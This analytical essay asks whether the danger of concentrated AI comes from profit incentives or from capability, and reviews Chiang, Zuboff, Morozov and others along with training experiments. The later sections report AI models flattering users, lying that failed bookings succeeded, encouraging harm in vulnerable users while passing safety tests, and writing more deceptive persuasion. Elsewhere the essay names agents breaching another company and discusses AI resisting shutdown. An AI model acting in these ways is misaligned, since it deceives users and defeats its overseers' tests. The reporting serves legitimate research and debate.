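# Profit motive or capability: where the danger of concentrated AI comes from

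## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Concentrated AI is advanced artificial intelligence that a few firms, states or people develop or control. The term fits the market of late 2026. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi began his review of that November's new models with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. Anthropic went public the same week at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

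Many people consider concentrated AI dangerous but disagree about why. On the profit explanation, the danger comes from the economic logic under which companies build and use AI. On the capability explanation, it comes from what AI systems can do, whatever their owners' incentives. The difference matters for policy because, if profit is the source, a different owner or business model should remove most of the danger. If capability is the source, the danger would remain even if a government bought out the companies.

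### Chiang and Alexander

The best-known exchange on the question began in December 2017 with *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. It discusses Elon Musk's story about an AI assigned to pick strawberries. The AI keeps improving itself and its harvest until strawberry fields cover the Earth and humanity dies as a side effect. Chiang thought this described technology companies well, because start-ups also pursue exponential growth, try to ruin their competitors and aim for a monopoly. He wrote that both the machine and corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people who run corporations presumably have it, he argued, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

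Chiang accepted that the fears were probably sincere, but he thought they reflected the people who held them. Billionaires who had pursued their own goals without restraint, he argued, expected a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, to do the same. He himself worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He wanted companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but not to abandon it.

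He put the view more briefly in a March 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, saying that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". According to the extracts in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang's interesting thoughts about AI* (2021), Klein had asked about the many people who worry that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had already answered the essay in January 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations resemble superintelligences, and explained this by classing both as "non-human optimizers", which push relentlessly towards a goal as evolution does towards reproduction, markets towards money and politics towards electability. They would therefore share some traits, including indifference to human values that they can recognise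 perfectly well. But he denied that this resemblance makes superintelligence unreal. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, because the same mechanism would drive both, yet nobody concludes that engineers will never build one. He also argued that the theory is hard to dismiss as the technology industry's picture of itself, because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked it out before the industry took an interest.

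This defeats Chiang's inference, but it doesn't show that the fear of AI is justified. Alexander's post contains no positive argument that an AI would behave as people fear. A reader complained about this in the comments. Alexander replied that he would answer an argument about AI itself once Chiang made one, and linked to an older explainer of his own. The reader thought Chiang had already made one, in a passage where he calls superintelligence so poorly defined that one could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems. That is a real objection, and answering it requires explaining why dangerous behaviour would be more likely than harmless behaviour.

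The post also does not refute Chiang's charge against corporations. If anything, it supports it, because Alexander's own example is Facebook, whose employees know that users value their offline friendships but have no incentive to act on that knowledge. Several commenters concluded that capitalism and AI could both be dangerous, for similar reasons.

### What each explanation claims

In its strongest form, the profit explanation does not depend on AI malfunctioning. A company has to earn a return, and it keeps the products and practices that earn one. When the good choice is less profitable, a manager who makes it loses ground to rivals who do not. Concentration then removes customers' usual defence, which is to switch to a competitor. In a later column, *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, which Portside republished, Klein imagined an assistant with access to his personal data that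 manipulates him, as designed, for whichever advertiser has paid the most. Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism, in which firms turn records of behaviour into profit, is the most developed account of this kind.

Chiang later extended the point to semi-autonomous AI. In a New Yorker essay excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he considers AI as semi-autonomous software that solves the problems people give it, and asks how to stop it from helping corporations make people's lives worse. So the profit explanation also applies to stronger AI, which on this view does more of the same damage in the same hands.

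In the capability explanation, capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, and autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out actions without human direction at each step. A chess program is highly capable at one narrow task and has almost no autonomy outside it, while an AI agent that browses the web, writes files and hands work to other agents has a good deal of both.

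Misalignment is harder to define. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that the intentions may be those of developers, users or society as a whole. This definition covers the manipulative assistant, which conflicts with what society wants, and so makes the profit explanation a special case of the problem that capability researchers describe. The two explanations stay separate under a narrower definition, in which misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. That definition excludes a company's deliberate decision to build a manipulative product.

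The capability explanation contains two claims that people often conflate. The first is that a system may act on aims of its own. This ends badly only if the system is both able to escape human control and disposed to do so, which is why *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats capabilities and propensities as separate properties. Researchers who expect such a disposition often appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. According to ASIS International's summary of the international report, some experts call loss of control implausible while others take it seriously.

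The other claim is that any owner may use a capable system that obeys orders to seize power. Someone who commands a hundred thousand such machines does not need to persuade a hundred thousand soldiers, and it makes little difference whether that person was first a chief executive or a government minister.

The two claims suggest conflicting remedies. Perfectly aligning a system with its developer would keep it under control and end the worry about machines with their own aims, but it would also give a would-be autocrat a completely dependable instrument. Loss of control also does not always mean that an AI sought it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI having gained it.

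### What it means to be the source of a danger

Chiang wrote that we should worry about how hard it is to run a business online without Google, not about Google's DeepMind research division. Epidemiologists have models in which several causes together produce a disease, and the distinctions they draw also apply well to the danger from AI.

A factor may be necessary, meaning the harm cannot happen without it. The tuberculosis bacterium is necessary for tuberculosis, though infection alone is not enough to cause the disease. Courts use a similar standard when they ask whether the damage would have happened "but for" the defendant's negligence.

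A weaker notion of cause is that the factor makes the harm more likely. Under Abraham Lilienfeld's 1957 definition, which the *Educational note* on types of causes reproduces, a factor is a cause of a disease if less exposure to it means less disease. Smoking is a cause of heart attacks in this sense, even though many people who never smoked have them.

Other causes work only in combination. In Kenneth Rothman's model, an outcome results from several components that are sufficient only together. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with household lighting. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source to shine. If any one of the five is missing, the lamp goes out, so each is fully responsible for the light, and the total causality is 500 per cent. The question of whether the bulb or the power station is the true source of the light therefore has no answer.

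The removal test for AI compares how far the probability of a particular harm would fall under two separate changes. The first removes the profit motive and keeps everything else about the system and its setting the same. The second keeps the profit motive and limits the capability instead. If r is the probability of the harm, the contribution of profit at high capability is r(profit, high) − r(no profit, high), and the contribution of capability under profit is r(profit, high) − r(profit, limited).

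Invented figures show how the answers can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening over a decade at a frontier company, and a 1 per cent chance if either the profit motive or the high capability is absent. Removing either factor then removes nine-tenths of the risk, so both camps can truthfully attribute 90 per cent of the danger to their own factor. They can only disagree about which factor is easier to remove.

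If a government with no interest in profit would push the same technology just as recklessly to keep up with a rival state, removing the profit motive would leave the probability at 10 per cent. Profit could still have contributed to a catastrophe that a company caused, since removing it would only replace one sufficient set of causes with another. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* analyses this pattern for diseases. Philosophers call a related problem preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts how this problem led David Lewis to revise his theory of causation substantially. The removal test is still useful for deciding who should own AI, even where it gives a poor account of what caused a particular accident.

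Technical and commercial causes can combine in a single accident. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision software. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Looking only at the last step before the harm would show a technical failure and miss the market pressure behind it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that in many situations a change in one actor's behaviour leaves the risk about the same. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so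 steep than which event set it off. This is a caution for the profit explanation too, because a buyout changes one actor and may leave the conditions that created the risk in place.

Chiang ran a removal test of his own in the 2021 interview. He asked how much anyone would fear a new technology if the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would fear it much less, though he did not claim that every technology would become benign. The fuller transcript in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* shows that he had layoffs in mind, and for layoffs the test is persuasive. But Denmark is full of companies that seek a profit, so his test removes the hardship of losing a job without removing the profit motive. Klein had also asked about extinction, and a safety net that helps dismissed workers would not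 obviously protect a population from a machine it cannot switch off.

### The grid

Crossing the two factors, profit motive present or absent and capability limited or high, gives four cells.

| Profit motive | Capability | Example | Profit explanation predicts | Capability explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Limited | Advertising-funded feed | Serious harm from a system that works as its owner intends | Real but bounded harm, because people can still correct the system or switch it off |
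| Present | High | Frontier AI company | Great danger, because the same logic has a stronger tool | Great danger, because of what the system can do |
| Absent | Limited | State camera network | Little of the harm that profit produces, so any abuse needs another source | Abuse limited by the number of officials available to act on the pictures |
| Absent | High | Frontier system run by a public body | Much less danger than at the company | About as much danger as at the company |

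Most of the public argument is about frontier companies, but their case cannot show which explanation is right. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who favor the profit explanation see a business that took risks with other people's computers to stay ahead of its competitors, while those who favor the capability explanation see software that broke into a company. Both explanations fit, and another 80 incidents of the same kind would not help to tell them apart.

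The feed is a more useful test because the two explanations imply different levels of harm from it. If systems of modest ability, tuned for advertising revenue, have done grave and lasting damage, then serious harm does not require high capability. That would not refute the claim that high capability brings further harms of a different order.

Neither explanation predicts much about the camera network, so it is a check on both. If a government with no shareholders and fairly ordinary software can do terrible things to its citizens, then a third factor is at work, which is power over people who cannot refuse it. Klein saw the difficulty and, responding to Chiang's remark, added that there is plenty to worry about when the state controls technology. He finally amended Chiang again to say that most fears about capitalism are really fears about our inability to regulate it. The amendment is sensible,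 but it moves the source of danger from profit to weak accountability, and a public owner can also be unaccountable. Anyone who adopts it can no longer predict that removing the profit motive will reduce the danger.

A frontier system controlled by a public body would be the decisive case, because the two explanations make contradictory predictions about it. No clear example exists. Public ownership was still a proposal in June 2026, when Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) described US officials as interested in a stake. Even a stake might give the government only cash-flow rights (a claim on the company's earnings) and leave control rights (the power to decide what the company does) with the existing management.

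Ackerman (2026) goes much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objecting to leaving what he calls a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. His objection combines the two explanations, but the one based on capability gives weaker support for nationalization, because a weapon of mass destruction would still be one under state ownership. Most people would probably rather see governments than billionaires hold such weapons, so the argument has some force. But it assumes that governments would be more careful owners, and no public frontier programme exists to test that assumption.

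The evidence has to come from partial cases. State surveillance removes much of the profit motive but usually involves systems of limited capability. Companies under state direction may have capable systems, but they still have revenues to protect. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is outside its maker's control after release, although a profit-seeking firm may have trained it. Publicly funded models come closest to removing the profit motive, but their capability has to be established model by model. A change of owner also changes the level of secrecy, the legal powers and the rivals involved, so no real case meets the removal test's requirement that everything else stay fixed.

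## How a logic of accumulation is said to cause harm

Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, set out her version of the profit explanation in the 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Her shorter *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, from the same year, explains the mechanism step by step. She calls it a logic of accumulation, meaning a set of economic pressures that a company must yield to if it wants to keep earning.

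### From search logs to predictions

In its early years Google kept records of what people searched for, mostly as a by-product, and then realised that the records could improve its search engine. Users supplied data and got better results in return, but this exchange, which Zuboff does not object to, left Google with nothing to sell.

In 2001, after the dot-com crash, investors pressed Google for revenue, and it began using the logs to make advertisements more relevant to the people who saw them. Zuboff calls such data behavioural surplus, meaning data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. The company turns the surplus into prediction products, which are calculations of what people will do now, soon or later. It sells these to businesses that can profit from them, at first mainly advertisers. The people whose behaviour it predicts are neither buyers nor sellers in this trade,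 and Zuboff compares them to a free raw material. Google's revenue grew from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

Rob Lucas, who reviewed the book in New Left Review, thinks the idea of a surplus makes little sense. Using data doesn't use it up, so none of it is left over, and one search record can both improve results and sell an advertisement. He says Zuboff mistakes two uses of data for two quantities. He is right, but she could still say that the harm begins when a company uses data to serve someone other than the person it describes. A government can do the same, however. Lucas points out that Zuboff also finds behavioural surplus in China's social credit system, which aims at social control rather than marketing. If so, the first step of her mechanism doesn't require a profit motive.

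### From prediction to intervention

Competition drives the later steps. Predictions improve with more data, so a company that wants to sell better ones has to collect more. Zuboff calls this the extraction imperative. Eventually the company also needs more varied data, so it extends its collection from the web into cars and homes, and from what people buy to their voices, faces and moods. Amazon, for example, agreed to install its Echo speakers in the nearly 5,000 rooms of the Wynn resort in Las Vegas, and made deals with home builders to put others in ceilings.

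The last step follows from the limits of forecasting. Suppose a café pays a platform for every customer it sends, and that fifty people in a crowd of a thousand would stop for coffee anyway. Better data can help the platform find those fifty, but to send more, it has to change what people do. Zuboff calls this "economies of action". One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game from Niantic Labs, which began inside Google. Restaurants and shops paid to take part, and the game led players to them.

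According to Zuboff, users' objections have little effect on companies that sell predictions to other businesses. Older companies needed the public as workers and customers, which gave them a reason to treat people tolerably. Henry Ford's five-dollar day is her symbol of that bargain. A company that sells predictions needs people mainly as a source of data, and it can make them dependent on its products. Buyers of Google's Nest thermostat who refuse its terms of service may lose software updates, with consequences as serious as frozen pipes. Two University of London scholars concluded that a buyer who connected other companies' devices and apps to the thermostat would have to review nearly a thousand contracts.

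Zuboff has good evidence that companies try to change behaviour, but less evidence of how far they succeed. She quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said that even a five per cent effect means making people do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. He was describing his own company's work and had good reason to think well of it. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov reviewed her book in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019) and objected to this reliance on what people in the industry say about themselves. According to a detailed Spanish summary of the review, published under the same title (cristobalrn, 2021), he complained that the method tends to find novelty where there is none. Researchers in cybernetics had discussed the feedback loops behind targeted advertising since the 1940s.

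Lucas also doubts that companies would want the total control that Zuboff describes, because people have only so much money. If a platform guaranteed ten restaurants that the same man would dine with each of them tonight, it would have to disappoint nine. He argues that it does better with predictions just accurate enough that several businesses will pay for a chance at the same customer. This isn't quite conclusive, because the platform could auction the man's dinner to the highest bidder. But it couldn't make him spend money he doesn't have, and other companies have to pay for advertising out of their own revenue. This limits how much a platform can earn from the last step of the mechanism, though a company that manipulates five per cent of its customers is probably well below that limit.

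### The puppet master

Zuboff draws a strong causal conclusion: "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet." She cites Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, who said in 2009 that search engines, including Google's, keep people's search data for some time. Zuboff replied that surveillance capitalism, not search engines, keeps the data, and that Schmidt had presented a business decision as a technical necessity.

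If she is right, the same sensors and algorithms could be used for something else if the economic orientation were removed. Early Google is the closest she has to a test of this. The search engine was much the same before and after 2001, but Google first used its logs only to serve users and later used them to serve advertisers too. This is evidence for the first steps of the mechanism, though from a single company. It is weaker evidence for the last step, since a game that steers people around a city needs smartphones as well as a paying restaurant.

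Zuboff says that surveillance capitalism is impossible to imagine without digital technology, so the harm requires both. The puppet metaphor adds only that surveillance capitalism directs the technology. This fairly describes a thermostat or a news feed. It fits an AI agent badly if the agent is autonomous enough to take steps its owner never asked for, because in the metaphor every movement starts with the puppeteer.

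Zuboff doesn't expect companies to change this orientation themselves. In a passage Morozov quotes, she compares asking Google to protect privacy to asking Ford to make each Model T by hand or a giraffe to shorten its neck. She thinks breaking the companies up wouldn't help much either, because it would produce ten surveillance capitalists in place of two. She therefore doesn't see concentration as the root of the problem, and she looks to legislation. *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) traces later harms to the founding economic operations and argues that democracies still have the authority to abolish those operations.

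In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), she said they hadn't because the methods were so unprecedented that people had trouble perceiving them, and because the methods arose when the political consensus was that regulation was a drag on business. She therefore sees weak regulation as one of the causes, which is close to Klein's view that the underlying fear is about our inability to regulate capitalism.

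### Surveillance capitalism or just capitalism

Morozov mainly asked whether any of this needs a new theory. According to cristobalrn's summary, he separated three claims in the book, one of them modest and another ambitious. He accepted the modest claim, that companies such as Google and Facebook harm users in their struggle for data, but thought it hardly justified 700 pages. The ambitious claim is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with imperatives that override the old ones. He found no proof of this, only the circular claim that surveillance capitalists carry out surveillance because surveillance capitalism requires it.

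Morozov offered a simpler account. Technology companies, like all companies, need to secure long-term profits. They do it by outgrowing their competitors, pushing costs onto others and using political influence, and they collect data where that helps. His best example is Uber, which didn't depend on advertising and lost billions of dollars a year, yet investors such as SoftBank kept funding it. Morozov thought they were paying for the chance that Uber would defeat its competitors and could then charge what it liked, and that data had little to do with their decision. He also noticed that Zuboff has no way of comparing harms, so she gives no reason to worry more about Alexa listening to Amazon's customers than about the regime Amazon imposes on its warehouse workers.

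Others have raised similar doubts. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* criticises Zuboff for imagining an earlier, kinder capitalism and overlooking how much the new exploitation resembles the old. Venkatesh's *Surveillance Capitalism* draws a close analogy between a platform's relations with its users and Marx's account of relations between capitalists and workers. The analogy supports Zuboff's view that something is wrong with the platform's relationship to its users, but suggests that the wrong isn't new.

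Zuboff has a reasonable reply. She says that competition and profit maximisation still operate, and that her imperatives work on top of them. The claim that companies seek profit is also too general to predict specific behaviour, such as a search company taking an interest in your mood. Zuboff's theory does predict this, and it implies that a company selling predictions will collect more data than one selling subscriptions to the same service. A researcher could test that implication by comparing pairs of similar companies. Zuboff would have to give up the ambitious claim, because Uber would then fall outside her theory, but that seems a reasonable concession.

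Zuboff's mechanism barely applies to an AI company that earns its money from subscriptions, because the company isn't selling predictions of anyone's behaviour. Morozov's account does cover such a company, and he remarked in 2019 that a theory based on profit could easily accommodate a shift from targeted advertising to cloud computing or AI. The danger is also harder to remove on his account. A ban on trading in behavioural predictions would deal with the cause if Zuboff is right, but if Morozov is right, the company would lose one profitable method and look for another. In a passage reproduced in *capitalism new clothes*, Morozov asks whether modifying behaviour through money is any less evil than oppressing people through data. He says that if we care only about the data, our complaint isn't about capitalism.

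### The missing state

Lucas thinks Zuboff was wrong to reduce technology to economic ends. States collected information on their populations long before Google, and in the United States the government usually led major technological change while business followed. Governments used punch-card machines to help run Nazi concentration camps and the internment of Japanese Americans. In the 1970s TRW, an aerospace and electronics company with close ties to the CIA, gathered data on tens of millions of American consumers to sell to lenders. Zuboff says little about PRISM, the US programme that collected data from internet companies, or about the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

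He also argues that the most serious danger comes from the state. A creepy advertisement on Facebook may not matter much, because the person who sees it can decline to buy. The information used to target it is far more troubling in the hands of someone who wants to track and neutralise political opponents.

Zuboff does discuss the state, as Lucas concedes, so the charge of neglect is too strong if it means that she ignored governments. In her account, American security agencies wanted more data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than the law let them collect, and were content for companies to gather it. *The Coup We Are Not Talking About* calls this unwritten policy surveillance exceptionalism and places the roots of surveillance capitalism in it. Zuboff cites the CIA's chief technology officer, who in 2013 described the agency's mission as "to collect everything and hang on to it forever"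 and acknowledged the internet companies that made this possible. Her account also weakens the puppet claim, because the agencies wanted the data for reasons unconnected with profit and would presumably have wanted it from a non-profit Google as well.

Zuboff could reply in two other ways. First, Naughton's *The goal is to automate us* (2019) observes that most democracies have at least some oversight of state surveillance but almost none of private surveillance. This is a good reason to start with companies, though only in a democracy. Second, Zuboff distinguishes the power of these companies from totalitarianism, saying that they want predictable customers and have no interest in murder or in reforming anyone's soul. That is plausible, but it implies that the profit motive can limit what an owner wants from a population, and a government that took over the same equipment might want much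 more.

### Technology problems and capitalism problems

In August 2026, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier applied a related argument to AI in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on Schneier on Security. They count an AI's tendency to mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks as a technological problem. They count who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether it takes publishers' content as capitalism problems, because the answers depend on incentives.

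Sanders and Schneier give the example of an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time to listen to patients and explain things, or the practice's managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. Sanders and Schneier say that market incentives, not technology, will determine which happens.

This argument is mostly right about the choice, but technology determines which choices are available. An assistant that saved a doctor a tenth of the working day couldn't replace four colleagues, however greedy the managers were. Profit also isn't the only incentive to give the remaining doctor more work. The managers of a public clinic with a fixed budget and a long waiting list would be tempted to do the same. They might spend the savings on more treatment instead of paying them to shareholders. That would be an improvement, but the remaining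 doctor would be just as busy.

The distinction is also less clear than it looks. Sanders and Schneier class sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a technological problem, but they attribute it to developers choosing to train models that please people with flattery. By their own criterion, that sounds like an incentive problem. Experiments on models trained for approval or sales can test how such an objective shapes behaviour.

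They conclude that society should steer AI towards public benefit rather than try to slow its improvement. They cite China's cheaper open models and Apertus, a Swiss model built by public institutions, as signs that other incentives produce different technology. But their conclusion holds only if the technological problems are faults that developers can fix as they go. Neither of their lists includes a highly competent system that pursues an aim nobody intended, and for that system the speed of improvement would matter a great deal.

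### Whether a growing economy makes a growth-seeking AI

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace that danger to the economy in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the post-growth school, which opposes pursuing GDP growth as a goal in wealthy countries. They argue that an economic system at odds with human wellbeing is unlikely to produce AI that serves human wellbeing, and they expect the system to worsen inequality and environmental damage and raise the risk of human extinction.

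Part of their case concerns jobs. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames the capitalist system for this. His prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't bear on extinction. Their argument about extinction is that if people develop human-level AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". A superintelligent system might then treat humans as resources for its own expansion.

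The paper gives little support for this step. A product doesn't usually inherit the aims of the company that made it, let alone those of the whole economy. A profit-seeking firm can make a pacemaker that regulates a heartbeat without trying to increase the firm's sales. AI could be different because its developers train it towards a measure of success, but that depends on whether the measure includes growth.

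Someone might deliberately give a powerful system the goal of growth by telling it to maximise GDP. O'Neill and colleagues consider this case, and they are right that it sounds dangerous. But developers ordinarily train on much narrower measures, such as user approval or success at a task. A model could also absorb the ideal of growth from the text it learns from, although that text includes plenty of criticism of growth. Or the goal could emerge through market selection, as companies keep the models that earn money and drop the rest. This is the most credible of the three routes, but it favours whatever sells, and a model may sell well because it follows instructions. None of these routes reliably leads from a growing economy to an AI that pursues growth.

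A better argument in the same paper is that competition, profit and speed pull developers away from safety. A company in a hurry may release a dangerous system that it doesn't understand, whether or not the system itself aims for growth. Growth would then raise the risk of extinction by making developers rush. How much of this risk would disappear in a post-growth economy depends on whether governments would keep racing each other.

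Their main remedy is satisficing, which they define as meeting several separate thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. A maximiser chooses the plan x with the highest score U(x). A satisficer accepts any plan for which sᵢ(x) ≥ mᵢ for every human need i and eⱼ(x) ≤ cⱼ for every environmental pressure j, where mᵢ is the minimum and cⱼ the ceiling. Each need has its own minimum, so more education can't make up for too little food. The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" diagram shows such limits, with a social foundation as the inner ring and an ecological ceiling as the outer one. They find it harder to imagine an AI destroying humanity if its task is to get everyone into the Doughnut than if its task is to maximise GDP.

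They have a point that a satisficer has no use for endless output, but it may still seek security. An AI with orders to keep every household above the minimum indefinitely would have reason to guard against anything that might push one below it, including people who wanted to switch the AI off. Instrumental convergence applies to modest goals too if the system aims to be certain of achieving them. An AI's goals also need not match the economy it was built in. A company in a growing economy could build an AI that satisfices, and a careless laboratory in a post-growth economy could build one that maximises.

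Some of the paper's other proposals deal with the danger more directly. Restricting the energy use of data centres or setting budgets for computing power could limit AI's capability, and favouring specialised tools over agents that make decisions on people's behalf limits its autonomy. A person who rejected everything the paper says about growth could still support both approaches.

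## How commercial objectives enter a model's behaviour

A company can't train a model directly on its profits, which arrive months later and depend on much besides the model's answers. It needs something it can measure in a single conversation, such as whether users clicked a thumbs-up, how long they kept chatting or whether they bought something. This stand-in for revenue can shape a model during training, when an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, and afterwards, when managers compare the finished versions and release the one with the best figures. If flattery or lies raise the score, training makes them more common and managers are more likely to release the version that produces them, even if nobody asked for either.

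Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from people's ratings or comparisons of answers, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Commercial objectives enter most easily at this last stage, because the ratings can come directly from customers.

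### Training for approval

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

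The same preference for approval then led OpenAI to pass the model in review. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

This account is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce flattery, since it comes from a company with strong reason to play the problem down. It is weaker evidence about profit, because it doesn't mention revenue and OpenAI's own published principles discouraged sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The quick withdrawal suggests that this feedback was a poor guide even to OpenAI's commercial interests, so a company seeking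 long-term profit would have corrected the same mistake. But it would have done so only until flattery stopped driving customers away, and a model can still be quite sycophantic at that point.

An early experiment took this kind of training much further. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model from Meta that already had safety training. They trained it over several rounds on the approval of simulated users, played by other language models. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs,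 steal or become violent.

At first every simulated therapy user rewarded such encouragement, which is unrealistic, so Williams and Carroll's team cut the share of users who did to 2 per cent. The model learned to identify those users by their background descriptions and encourage them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed, so a company could run those tests in good faith and still release the model.

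The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, improved the model's test scores but barely reduced its harmful therapy answers. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them.

The experiment had no real users, and parts of it were artificial. In the advice task, for example, the simulated users who went ahead with a harmful act had a good experience and rated the model highly. The experiment therefore shows what behaviour this kind of training can produce, but not how often that behaviour occurs in commercial products. Williams and colleagues blame imperfect feedback and expect that models can exploit paid raters too. But a model normally has no information about a paid rater, whereas a conversation can reveal that a customer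 is vulnerable. Customers' ratings are also free, and satisfied customers use the product more, so companies have a profit motive to choose the more dangerous kind of feedback.

### Customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win contests by writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, a panel of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages. One method trained the model on the majority's choice. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the panel's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check messages on 1,024 new subjects per task for misconduct.

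The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeds 50%. The other columns give the percentage of messages with the problem before and after training.

| Task and problem | Qwen gain | Qwen: before → after | Llama gain | Llama: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 5.9 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
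| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 4.9 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 3.0 | 26.69 → 29.87 | 4.9 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.66 → 4.79 | 2.4 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 7.5 | 1.60 → 1.86 | 2.4 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Most of the figures rose, but less dramatically than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, equivalent to about one extra misleading pitch in every 300. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales barely changed, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

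El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18 and 19 per cent on average, but election disinformation showed no average change and encouragement of harm fell slightly. They also asked real people to compare Llama's product descriptions, and the trained model's version was preferred in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the persuasion works on humans, but it doesn't test whether humans reward the false claims. Real customers can look things up and punish a lie. El and Zou also didn't compare their models with ones trained for as long on a harmless goal, so some of the increase may come from the extra training itself.

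El and Zou describe these results as the product of market competition, but the prize in the election task is votes, not profit. Election disinformation still rose by about 25 per cent on average with the first audience, close to the 29 per cent rise in sales misrepresentation. If the result is sound, replacing profit with another prize leaves the level of deception roughly the same. In both tasks, models compete for the approval of people who can't check what they read. A ruling party that trained a model to raise its approval ratings could expect similar trouble.

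Commercial interests may still affect which kinds of competition people can train models for. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material through the company's service, OpenAI rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention.

### Advertising and companions

Advertising can put a company's revenue in direct conflict with a user's request for advice. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft say sponsored content should stay distinct from ordinary answers and shouldn't influence them. The paper warns that labels may not be enough, because users can overlook a sponsored recommendation inside a chatbot's reply. US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven large AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

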